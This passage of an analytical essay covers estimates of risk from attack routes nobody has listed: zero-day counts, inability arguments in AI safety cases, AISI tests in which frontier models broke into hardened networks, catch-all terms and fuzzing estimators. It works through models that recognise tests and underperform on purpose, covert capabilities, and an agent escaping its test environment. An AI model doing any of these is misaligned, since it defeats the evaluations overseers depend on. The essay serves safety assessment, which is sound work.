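One of their examples has two machines behind a firewall. Machine 1 runs a web server and a remote-login service. Machine 2, the target, runs the same login service, and the firewall blocks outside connections to it. Since none of the services has a known flaw, a vulnerability scanner would report the network as secure. The administrator can leave Machine 1's login service open to everyone or use a packet filter to limit it to approved addresses.

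| Way to reach Machine 2 | Flaws needed, login open | Flaws needed, login restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Web server on Machine 1, then login service on Machine 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Login service on Machine 1, then the same service on Machine 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Firewall, then login service on Machine 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the login service open, k is 1, because one flaw in the login software works on both machines. The filter raises k to 2, because an outsider must defeat it first. The scanner would have given the same result for both settings.

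Computing k can also correct intuitions about security. In another network, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to take over an important server, and the administrator wants to add a backup. Depending on where the backup goes, k stays at 2, rises to 3 or falls to 1. It falls when the backup opens a new path to the original server. Replacing identical web servers with ones of different brands can also leave k unchanged if the shortest attack needs only one of them.

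Finding k exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. The running time of Wang and colleagues' general procedure can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Checking whether k meets a fixed threshold is much faster. To show that k is at least 3 in a network with 200 possible unknown exploits, an analyst needs to rule out the 200 single exploits and the 19,900 pairs. Finding k is also manageable when attackers use each machine mainly to reach the next, because the problem then resembles finding the shortest path through a map. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues also point out, in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, that the original method assumed the analyst already had a complete attack graph.

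### Which flaws count as distinct

The value of k depends on which flaws the analyst treats as the same. Wang and colleagues count two exploits as one if they use the same vulnerability. They also count taking over a service and gaining a higher privilege on that machine as one if the first immediately gives the attacker the second because the service isn't isolated from the rest of the machine. Analysts have to judge both cases from how similar the services are and how strong the isolation is.

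An error here makes the network look safer than it is. If the web server, filter, firewall and login service all shared a piece of code, a single flaw in it might defeat all four, and k would then be 1 even with the login service restricted. Attackers have a reason to look for such flaws. An analyst can guard against this error by also calculating k as if every flaw were the same, which gives the lowest value the judgment could produce.

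Wang and colleagues deliberately leave probabilities out, though they note that the chance of having all the necessary flaws falls exponentially with their number if flaws are independent. The protection is weaker when several sequences share a flaw, as they do in the two-machine network. Every way in needs the flaw in the login service. With the login service restricted, the attacker also needs at least one of three others: in the web server, the filter or the firewall. If the attacker has each flaw independently with probability v, the chance of reaching Machine 2 is v when the login service is open and v × [1 − (1 − v)³] when it is restricted:

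| Chance of having any given flaw | Login open (k = 1) | Login restricted (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% |

The restriction makes the attack seventeen times less likely when flaws are rare but hardly helps when they are easy to find, even though k is 2 throughout.

Well-funded attackers could collect several flaws before AI systems helped them. As Wang and colleagues mention, the Stuxnet worm, which targeted industrial control systems, used four zero-day attacks. AI systems are now making such flaws easier to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's tests of whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest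 category. These results suggest that v is rising, though the percentages are not values of v, because an attacker on a particular network needs flaws in particular services.

The method still depends on a list, but of machines, services and connections instead of attacks. Defenders can check this list, unlike a list of undiscovered flaws, because they built the network. But a forgotten connection makes k wrong, and so does an attack that needs no network connection, which Wang and colleagues place outside their model. They can represent an insider as an attacker who starts with some access to the network, but the bound becomes trivial if every machine might have a disloyal user.

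### When a model lacks a needed capability

In AI safety cases, the condition is often a capability. In an *inability argument*, analysts argue that a model cannot cause a harm because every route to it requires something the model cannot do. For instance, if a model cannot carry out a long plan without help, analysts don't have to list the long plans it might attempt. The argument also requires no claim about the model's goals, which developers find hard to measure.

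The argument still fails if some route does not need the capability, or if a person, a tool or another model can supply it. Tests may also miss a capability that the model has. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability, and that their tests would reveal it 80% of the time. A model without it always fails. After the model fails, the chance that it has the capability is still

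(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 7.9%

If the model sometimes recognizes a test and deliberately does badly, so that the tests reveal the capability only 40% of the time, the same failure leaves a 20.5% chance that the model has the capability. When the AI system is the adversary, it can weaken the evidence for the limit without finding a new route.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a partial argument of this kind. In its case about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that its threat modeling is sufficient. The more firmly the first claim holds, the less the case depends on the second, because a model that cannot act covertly cannot use a covert route that Anthropic overlooked. Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger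 than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize evaluations more often than it thinks.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

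A judgment based on a model's inability covers unlisted routes better than one based on safeguards, because a safeguard usually blocks particular routes. But it applies only to models with the capabilities that were judged, and it gets weaker with each more capable model, while a developer can strengthen its safeguards over time.

It is also getting harder to show that a model lacks a capability. In June, METR (2026) summarized its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. It had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had supplied some further evidence. This forecast is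 reasonable but much weaker than a bound, since a trend does not rule out a jump in capabilities.

Reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research show that the safety margin is shrinking. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automated research and development. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

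### How an inability argument expires

Such a limit can disappear quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

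AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models compromised this network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

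The builders had placed no route for the models to find, so every successful run used a route they had not listed. An analyst could reasonably have concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that this model was unlikely to break into such a network. Twelve failures in a row would rule out a success rate above 22% for that model at 95% confidence, but would put no bound on the next model's rate.

The result is less informative about real companies, because the test favored the attackers in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the conditions:

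- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One set of Windows security features was off, and the software lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
- A setup error gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

The setup error shows how attackers can avoid a shared step. AISI had intended the models to break into outward-facing machines before they could reach protected internal services, but the error let them skip that stage. An analyst who had used that stage to cap the risk would have been wrong, even with a correct estimate of its difficulty. Isolation has also failed in real tests of AI agents.

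The cost of a search matters as much as its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If a search cost that little in the three-route example, every attacker would search. The risk would then be the 11% already calculated if each search had a 50% chance of success, or the full 20% if every search succeeded.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary evaluations also could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework, and that it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Once a developer can no longer claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it has to rely on safeguards,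 and must again ask whether they cover every route.

Developers can try to estimate how long an inability argument will hold. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubles every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubles every 4.7 months. If a harm requires tasks eight times longer than current models can manage, the limit would last for three doublings, which is 24 months on the earlier estimate and about 14 on the later one. Newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections, so a safety case that relies on inability should be scheduled for review well before the limit is forecast to end.

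### How these limits do on the four tests

Closing route A leaves the 3% cap unchanged, so the operators would not count a reduction in risk that attackers may cancel by switching to another route. Attackers can still go around the checkpoint, and a stricter checkpoint gives them more reason to try, so the operators should reconsider x whenever they lower the 3%.

If every route really does pass through a checkpoint, an attacker cannot find a way around it by searching longer. The number k accounts for effort less well, because it stays the same when unknown flaws become easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a larger k when more such flaws are available, which would help if someone kept the requirement up to date. Inability arguments depend on how much effort the evaluators put in. AISI noted that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could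 have improved its results, so an attacker who puts in more effort than the evaluators did may have a capability that the tests failed to show.

A true limit still holds after it is published, but publishing it tells attackers which assumption to attack. If the limit rests on an argument that a model is unable to do something, the model could learn what the tests look like and which score would count against it. Developers can publish the conclusion and keep the test tasks secret.

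One successful attack can refute any of these limits, but a long run of failures supports them only for the attackers and methods involved. Wang and colleagues had no data to check k against real attacks, which would have required both attack records and full details of the networks. Data that leave by another path never appear in the checkpoint's logs, so the operators need a separate way to detect stolen data before they can treat a clean log as evidence for the cap.

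## Explicit catch-all terms

An analyst who cannot find a condition that every attack route must meet can still add a catch-all term for unlisted routes to the risk model. The total then covers every route, provided someone can estimate the size of that term.

### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick argued that adding an "other" category to a list of scenarios has some use, though they admitted that it looks at first like a logical trick. In their view, it replaces an emotional question about what the analysts haven't thought of with one that people can answer from evidence, which is how much probability to give the category. Analysts always have at least the evidence that no scenario in the category has occurred yet, since they would otherwise have put it on the list. They can use Bayes' theorem to turn that fact into an estimate.

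Kaplan and Garrick give no worked figures, but a standard calculation shows how the estimate behaves. Suppose analysts believe, before looking at the record, that unlisted scenarios occur at a rate λ of roughly 0.1 a year. They express their uncertainty with a gamma distribution of shape 1 and rate 10, a curve that is highest at zero, falls steadily and has a mean of 1/10. If the true rate is λ, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives

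e^(−10λ) × e^(−λT) = e^(−(10 + T)λ)

This is a curve of the same kind, with a mean of 1/(10 + T) after T years without an event. The estimate falls to 0.05 a year after ten years and to 0.01 after 90.

The result depends heavily on how confident the analysts were in their initial estimate. A gamma distribution with shape 0.1 and rate 1 also has a mean of 0.1, but ten years without an event reduce it to 0.009. With shape 10 and rate 100, the same ten years reduce it only to 0.091. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability. Analysts can reasonably hope for such agreement about a turbine, because their shared evidence includes the design and the records of similar machines. They have no comparable evidence for choosing a starting distribution for scenarios that nobody has thought of.

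Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, was more cautious about what a record of zero events can show. If a hundred laboratory mice receive a dose and none falls ill, the experiment rules out high illness rates but doesn't show which of the lower rates is the true one. Any statement about very low rates then has to come from other evidence.

### What the update assumes

The method always counts zero events in the "other" category, because analysts add each unforeseen attack to the list once they understand it. If two such attacks happened during the ten years, the update would still give 0.05 a year, and it would give the same result after twenty. Counting attacks that were unlisted *when they happened* would give (1 + 2)/(10 + 10) = 0.15 a year, which is higher than the starting estimate. That may be somewhat too high, because the two routes have since left the category, but this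 estimate does rise when surprises occur.

The update also assumes that somebody would have noticed an event. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) cites a finding that zero-day flaws stay undetected for 312 days on average. A delay that long hardly matters over a ten-year record. But if every attack took that long to detect, an AI service that had run for one year without a known incident would have only 53 days of usable evidence.

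For attackers, the most important assumption is that years are the right measure of exposure. A turbine runs in much the same way every year, but attackers may search much harder in some years than in others. If attackers searched equally hard in each of the past ten years, and one year of that searching counts as one unit, the estimated rate is 0.05 events per unit. If they do ten units of searching next year, the expected number of events rises to 0.5, and the chance of at least one event rises from about 5% to 33%.

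Steady growth in searching also makes a record without events weaker evidence of low risk. If searching has doubled every year for a decade, the decade's total is only about two units, where one unit is the latest year's amount. An estimate that again starts at 0.1 events per unit then falls only to 1/12, or 0.083. If searching doubles again next year, the expected number of events that year is 0.17. Counting years instead of units of searching would have halved the estimated risk.

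Only searches for unlisted routes belong in this count. Most of the attackers whom Allodi and Massacci studied kept using an exploit that worked, so ten years of frequent attacks may include little searching. But ten times as much searching may not lead to ten times as many routes, because attackers who all use the same AI model may look in the same places, and attackers find the easiest routes first.

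### The leak term

In a probabilistic network, the catch-all is the leak term, which Murray and colleagues left at zero. It usually belongs to a *noisy-OR gate*, which combines causes by the OR-gate formula given earlier. The leak p₀ acts as one more cause that is always present:

P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) … (1 − pₘ)

In the three-route example, attackers who try route A succeed 2% of the time. A leak of 1% raises this to 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%. To make the leak reflect adversarial selection, the operators can set it to the share of attackers who use the unlisted route times that route's success rate, which is 0.3 × 20% = 6%. The gate then gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.98 = 7.88%.

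The selection formula gave 7.4% for the same situation. The two differ because the gate allows every attacker to try everything. Of the 30% who use the unlisted route, four in five fail, and the gate gives these attackers a second chance through route A:

0.3 × 0.8 × 2% = 0.48 percentage points

The selection formula assumes that each attempt uses only one route, so a CHOICE gate would reproduce the 7.4%. The better figure depends on whether a failed attempt gets the attacker caught.

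A leak can also count the same risk twice. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, built a network of about 30 variables with a plant pathologist to diagnose root damage in apple trees. The expert judged that a tree would grow late in the season with probability 0.1 if none of the modeled causes was present, 0.6 after a warm fall and 0.8 after late pruning. The last two figures already include growth from unmodeled causes, so Henrion's formula takes the leak out of each before combining them:

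P = 1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

The expert's direct judgment for a warm fall and late pruning together was 0.9. The same correction applies to route A if the 2% came from incident records. If the 2% is the share of *all* attempts that succeeded while A was the only known way in, it already includes the leak, and the total stays at 2%. The operators should add a leak only if they measured route A by itself, for instance by having testers attack through that route.

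Modelers usually assume that leaks are small. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes a network for diagnosing car faults that includes leak entries such as "engine start other", each much less likely than the listed causes of the same fault combined. That is sensible for cars, because mechanics can count the breakdowns that had none of the usual causes, and nobody is searching for new ways to make the car fail. By contrast, in the three-route example, the leak that reflects selection is three times the success rate of the best listed route.

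*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), which covers small and medium-sized businesses, also keeps the leak fixed unless there is a reason to change it. For one variable, the financial barriers a business faces, the leak has a mean of 4%, on the grounds that unmodeled causes are rare, and a 95% range of 0.1% to 14%. A fixed leak does little harm there because financial barriers don't adapt to a model. If an analyst used the same range for unlisted attacks, the risk from attackers who try route A could range from 2.1% to 16%.

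Leaks can also be invisible in a network's diagram. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) explains that drawing every leak as a separate node would have almost doubled the size of one network, so the modelers stored the leaks in its probability tables instead.

Past attacks give some guidance on where to put a leak. Jibunoh and colleagues reviewed 20 years of incidents and found that attackers exploited new flaws but behaved in familiar ways. This suggests that leaks on steps such as "getting into the network" would cover more surprises than a catch-all for entirely new kinds of attack. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of records suggests. The two largest collections, with 380 and 892 entries, include only attacks that exploited an undisclosed flaw, so they were bound to show novelty in the flaw. The 42 incidents that the team gathered itself are a better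 test, but the sample is small.

### What evidence says about "something else"

Philosophers and statisticians have a more basic objection to catch-alls. Using Bayes' theorem involves comparing how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence, and no definite prediction follows from "something else."

The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about catch-all terms in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints in part. Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and it never is. Savage answered that anyone can complete the list with "something else", which works as long as they can believe in good faith that it is improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true, which nobody can give.

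Dennis Lindley argued that a probability is always conditional on the hypotheses under discussion, and that the remaining hypotheses can be given some probability ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance". Egon Pearson warned that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Readers can easily make this mistake with a risk estimate of 2% that is conditional on attackers using the listed routes, and take it for the overall risk.

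Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, show what survives if analysts take Barnard's objection seriously. They build on a suggestion that Abner Shimony made in 1970: include a catch-all hypothesis, but give it no numerical probability. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that result is

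- 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, if the kitchen follows the rules
- 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, if it does not

If the inspector first thought breaking the rules and following them were equally likely, breaking them is now 3.2 million times more probable. That ratio holds whatever the inspector thinks about other explanations. But the probability of either hypothesis on its own is undefined, because it depends on how likely five positives would be under "something else".

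The catch-all's updated probability depends heavily on how likely five positives would be under the unknown explanation. From a starting probability of 1%, it rises to 98% if the positives would be certain and falls below 0.01% if they would have a one-in-a-million chance. The inspector eventually thinks of a specific explanation, that the test strips are contaminated, and only then can calculate anything.

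Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, considered the probability of evidence under a catch-all impossible to assess, because it would require predicting the future of science. Salmon instead compared only the theories that people have proposed. A risk analyst following this approach would say, for example, that route A is twice as dangerous as route B, but would give no total. Like a loose worst-case bound, this helps operators decide which route to fix first but not whether total risk is within a limit.

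Kaplan and Garrick's update avoids the objection only when the evidence is that no events have occurred. They define the "other" category by its rate, and any rate gives a definite probability of no events. The objection still applies to richer evidence. Suppose the operators of the AI service see a burst of strange requests that match no listed attack. They cannot work out from a rate of 0.05 a year how likely such requests would be if somebody had found a new route.

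A model with a catch-all also needs a rule for changing its probability after a discovery. The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability. He disliked the consequence that later theories get less and less probability. If each newly discovered route took half of a 6% leak, only 0.75% would remain after three discoveries. That would be right for a fixed system with a few flaws, but an AI service changes with every update, and each change can add routes. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by leaving the size of the catch-all undefined. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that their method loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of settling on the true hypothesis as data accumulate, and offers a modified method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

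### A published figure for unforeseen risks

Some authors give a number for unforeseen risks anyway. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, within the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* goes through his figures. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. He gives a separate "other" entry 1 in 50, but it covers risks he names, such as nanotechnology, so it is not a catch-all in the sense used here.

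Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is a personal judgment, equal to about a fifth of his total of 1 in 6. He says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts this one anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. The essay describes even that range as surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord notes that people discovered many of the known risks only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that they are running out. This is a good reason to set the catch-all well above zero, but it does not justify choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 300. For AI, Ord could split the estimate into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Nobody can split a risk this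 way without some idea of how it would come about.

Ord has a much stronger argument for natural risks, including undiscovered ones. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk must be far lower. This is the same kind of inference as Kaplan and Garrick's, but it uses a very long record and concerns hazards that, unlike attackers, do not search for new ways to cause harm. Ord adds the condition that natural risk has not been increasing over time. Human-made risks do not meet that condition, including attacks by people whose tools improve every year.

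### Three ways to set a catch-all

A catch-all can be a constant, a multiple of the listed risk, or a quantity that depends on how much attackers search. In the three-route example, all three versions start at 6% before any fix. The fixed version stays at 6%, and the proportional version is always three times the success rate of the best listed route. The effort-based version uses the search model from the discussion of games, in which a virtual move stood for the unlisted route and attackers searched whenever the expected gain exceeded the cost. The table shows each catch-all, with the total risk from the noisy-OR gate in brackets.

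| Catch-all | Before any fix | Route A fixed | Both routes fixed | No fix, searching costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6% (7.9%) | 6% (6.9%) | 6% (6.1%) | 6% (7.9%) |
| Proportional | 6% (7.9%) | 3% (4.0%) | 0.3% (0.4%) | 6% (7.9%) |
| Effort-based | 6% (7.9%) | 6.3% (7.3%) | 6.6% (6.7%) | 10% (11.8%) |

The proportional catch-all moves in the wrong direction. It falls from 6% to 0.3% when defenders close the listed routes, even though attackers then have more reason to look for others. After both fixes, it gives a total about seventeen times lower than the effort-based catch-all does. A developer using the proportional version could meet almost any limit by fixing the routes on its own list.

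Shortening the list has a similar effect. If analysts delete route A from the model without fixing it, route A becomes an unlisted route, and the catch-all should grow to cover it. The proportional version instead falls from 6% to 3%, because B is now the best route on the list.

Proportional catch-alls are still appealing because a judgment like "our scenarios cover about a quarter of the risk" is easy to express. A regulator who multiplied the damage from SaferAI's nine scenarios by a constant to estimate total cyber risk would be using one. The method is reasonable when the listed risk changes for a reason that affects unlisted routes equally. If the number of attackers doubles, damage from both listed and unlisted routes probably rises. A defense that works against every kind of intrusion, such as keeping less confidential data, lowers both. It is an error to apply the same multiplier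 after repairing one particular route.

A fixed catch-all is less misleading in this example. It omits the extra searching after a fix, but the resulting error is only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points because search costs vary widely among these attackers. Its larger error is in the last column, where it omits the four points added by lower search costs. An analyst who expects search costs to stay much the same for a year could defend a fixed catch-all for that long, but few could defend it for longer because AI tools are improving so fast.

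The effort-based version needs a measure of how much attackers search for new routes, but defenders see only part of that search. Operators can count accounts that probe their service, but not attackers who study a copy of the same software on their own computers. They could use the price of a search as a substitute, for instance by paying testers to look for new routes and recording what each attempt costs.

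### Catch-alls under the four tests

Fixed and proportional catch-alls don't account for attackers switching to unlisted routes. An effort-based catch-all does if the analyst predicts how much more attackers will search after a listed route is closed. If the analyst uses last year's amount of searching instead, the catch-all is effectively fixed and also fails the test of effort.

Publishing the list of studied routes can make any of these catch-alls too low, because a catch-all is an average over what attackers are expected to do, not an upper limit. If publication leads another 10% of attackers to use the unlisted route, the correct leak in the example rises from 6% to 8%. Kaplan and Garrick's update has a further weakness, because ten quiet years while the list was secret are poor evidence about the first year after its publication. An analyst using an effort-based catch-all can include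 the extra search effort that publication will provoke, but must guess its size.

Analysts can update a catch-all from evidence if they record the date on which each route joined the list, because they can then count the attacks that were unlisted at the time. In the earlier calculation, one such attack in the eleventh year would raise the estimate from 0.05 to 2/21, or 0.095 a year, whereas adding its route to the list without counting the attack as unlisted would lower the estimate to 0.048. For a leak, analysts can count the successes that no listed route explains. In 200 traced attempts, a leak of 1% implies about two of these and a leak of 6% about twelve, enough to tell the two values apart. These counts don't measure damage. Kaplan and Garrick's triplet for the "other" category needs a damage figure as well as a frequency, and a category in which nothing has happened provides no data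 for estimating damage.

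## Estimating remaining routes from what testers have found

Defenders can get data on unlisted routes without waiting for attacks by paying testers to look for them. The record of what the testers found also gives information about what they missed. If nearly every find repeats an earlier one, there is probably little left to find by the same kind of search. Statisticians have formulas that turn such a record into a number, which an analyst could use as a catch-all term. Because the formulas use what the testers did, the analyst doesn't have to ask them for a probability.

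### Kinds that appear once

The best-known formula needs only two counts. If testers make n random trials, and f₁ kinds of failure turn up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the *missing mass* (the probability that the next random sample is of a kind not yet seen) is

M ≈ f₁ / n

With 12 such kinds in 1,000 trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about 1.2%.

The reason is that any trial in the record could have come last. A trial in that position would have shown a new kind only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 trials in 1,000. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the formula while working on the Enigma code and had a simple demonstration of it, but I. J. Good, who published the formula in 1953, later forgot the details. Turing's demonstration may therefore have differed from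 this one.

A count of 12 is small, so chance variation gives the estimate a range of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the formula to false statements by language models, uses such a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz. With 1,000 trials, it places the missing mass within 6.6 percentage points of its expected value, with 97.5% confidence. Narrowing that to half a point would take about 175,000 trials.

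The estimate also depends on how analysts sort failures into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sorts a model's outputs by their wording, so paraphrases count as separate kinds. That raises f₁ and makes the estimate higher and more cautious. An analyst who wants a low estimate can use broader kinds instead. If the 12 rare failures were all flaws in web applications, grouping them under one heading would reduce both f₁ and the estimate to zero, and an unlisted web flaw would no longer count as new.

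### A probability for testers

The 1.2% applies to another trial by the same testers, run the same way, but attackers choose routes differently. Suppose the testers of the AI service in the three-route example try the third route, which succeeds 20% of the time, in one trial out of 1,000. They have a 0.02% chance per trial of seeing it work, and an 82% chance of never seeing it work in 1,000 trials. If 30% of attackers use the route, an average attacker has a 6% chance per attempt of succeeding through it, 300 times the testers' rate.

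An analyst could allow for the difference by assuming that no kind of failure is more than w times as common among attackers as among testers. The attackers' missing mass is then at most w × M, which is 12% if M is 1.2% and w is 10. The analyst has to assume w because nobody can measure it for a route that no tester has found. The bound is useless once w reaches 84, because it then exceeds 100%, and the true ratio in the example is 300.

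### Searches that learn

Software testing provides the best evidence on how well these estimates work, because engineers can run a test for another day and count what else they find. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like an ecological survey, in which each input is a sample and the pieces of code it reaches are species. In the paper's preliminary study, the estimators performed well even for AFL, a fuzzer that adapts its search as it runs.

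A *blackbox* fuzzer draws every input in the same way. A *greybox* fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code and creates later inputs by altering the saved ones. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators made for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk of a greybox campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls to the allowed risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low.

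They call the cause *adaptive bias*, meaning that the probability of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign. Suppose a program crashes only when four particular bytes of its input have the right values. A blackbox fuzzer has to guess all four at once, and each input has a one in 256⁴ chance of doing so, or about one in 4.3 billion. A greybox fuzzer can save an input that gets the first byte right and then work on the second. If it always alters the correct byte, it needs about 1,000 tries. Once it has three bytes right, its chance per input is one in 256, some 17 million times higher than at the start. A record of the early tries contains no sign of that increase.

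An intruder who uses passwords from one machine to get into the next is building on earlier attempts, and so is an AI agent that learns from error messages. Their early failures are therefore poor evidence that later attempts will fail.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of estimator to deal with this. The *Reset* estimator counts only the rare finds made since the fuzzer last saved an input. The *Mean Local* estimator calculates a figure for each saved input and averages these figures, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested both on eight widely used programs, with 20 campaigns of 24 hours for each.

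The Reset estimator was too low on every program, by a factor of at least 100 and typically about 2,600. The Mean Local estimator was too high on every program, by factors from 13 to about 740. Although both were built specifically for adaptive search, their estimates typically differed by a factor of more than 100,000. Neither comes close to measuring the risk, but Mean Local is the better choice for comparing a risk with a limit because it errs upwards, whereas Reset could lead a tester to stop while discoveries were still likely.

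### One discovery that counts a thousand times

Even when the search does not adapt, the Good-Turing estimate can be far too high. A single run of a program reaches many pieces of code, and some of them can only be reached together. In an example from Lee and Böhme, four pieces of code have each been reached exactly once after 99 runs, so the estimate is about 4%. The next run enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of pieces reached exactly once rises to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

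To fix this, they count the *runs* that contain at least one such piece. The hundredth run raises that count from two to three, so the estimate is 3%.

To check this, they let the fuzzer, with its adaptive features switched off, run for 48 hours. At any moment in the first 24 hours, they could compare each estimate with what happened when the fuzzer made the same number of runs again. These figures come from single campaigns on FreeType, which draws fonts, and libpng, which reads images:

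| Program and time | Pieces of code seen once | Runs containing one | Later runs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType, 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| FreeType, 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |
| libpng, 6 hours | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| libpng, 24 hours | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The Good-Turing estimate is right only if the second column matches the last. For FreeType, the estimate was more than seven times too high after a day, while the count of runs was almost exact. For libpng, the correction made no difference because no two rare pieces appeared in the same run.

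Across the eight programs, the new estimator's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimator's. The improvement mattered most for deciding when to stop testing. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate fell to that level after seven minutes, while the Good-Turing estimate took nearly six hours.

Fuzzing is much more likely to reach new code than to find a new bug. Lee and Böhme also tested four programs in which fuzzing finds bugs within a day, and compared the estimates with the chance of triggering a bug not yet found. The new estimator was roughly 40 to 350 times too high, and Good-Turing 125 to 3,600 times. Lee and Böhme expected an overestimate, since most new code contains no bug. The estimates are safe as upper bounds but loose, like many of the worst-case bounds.

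The correction applies directly to tests of AI agents. If an agent escapes its test environment once and then does ten things no tester has seen before, an analyst should record one discovery rather than ten.

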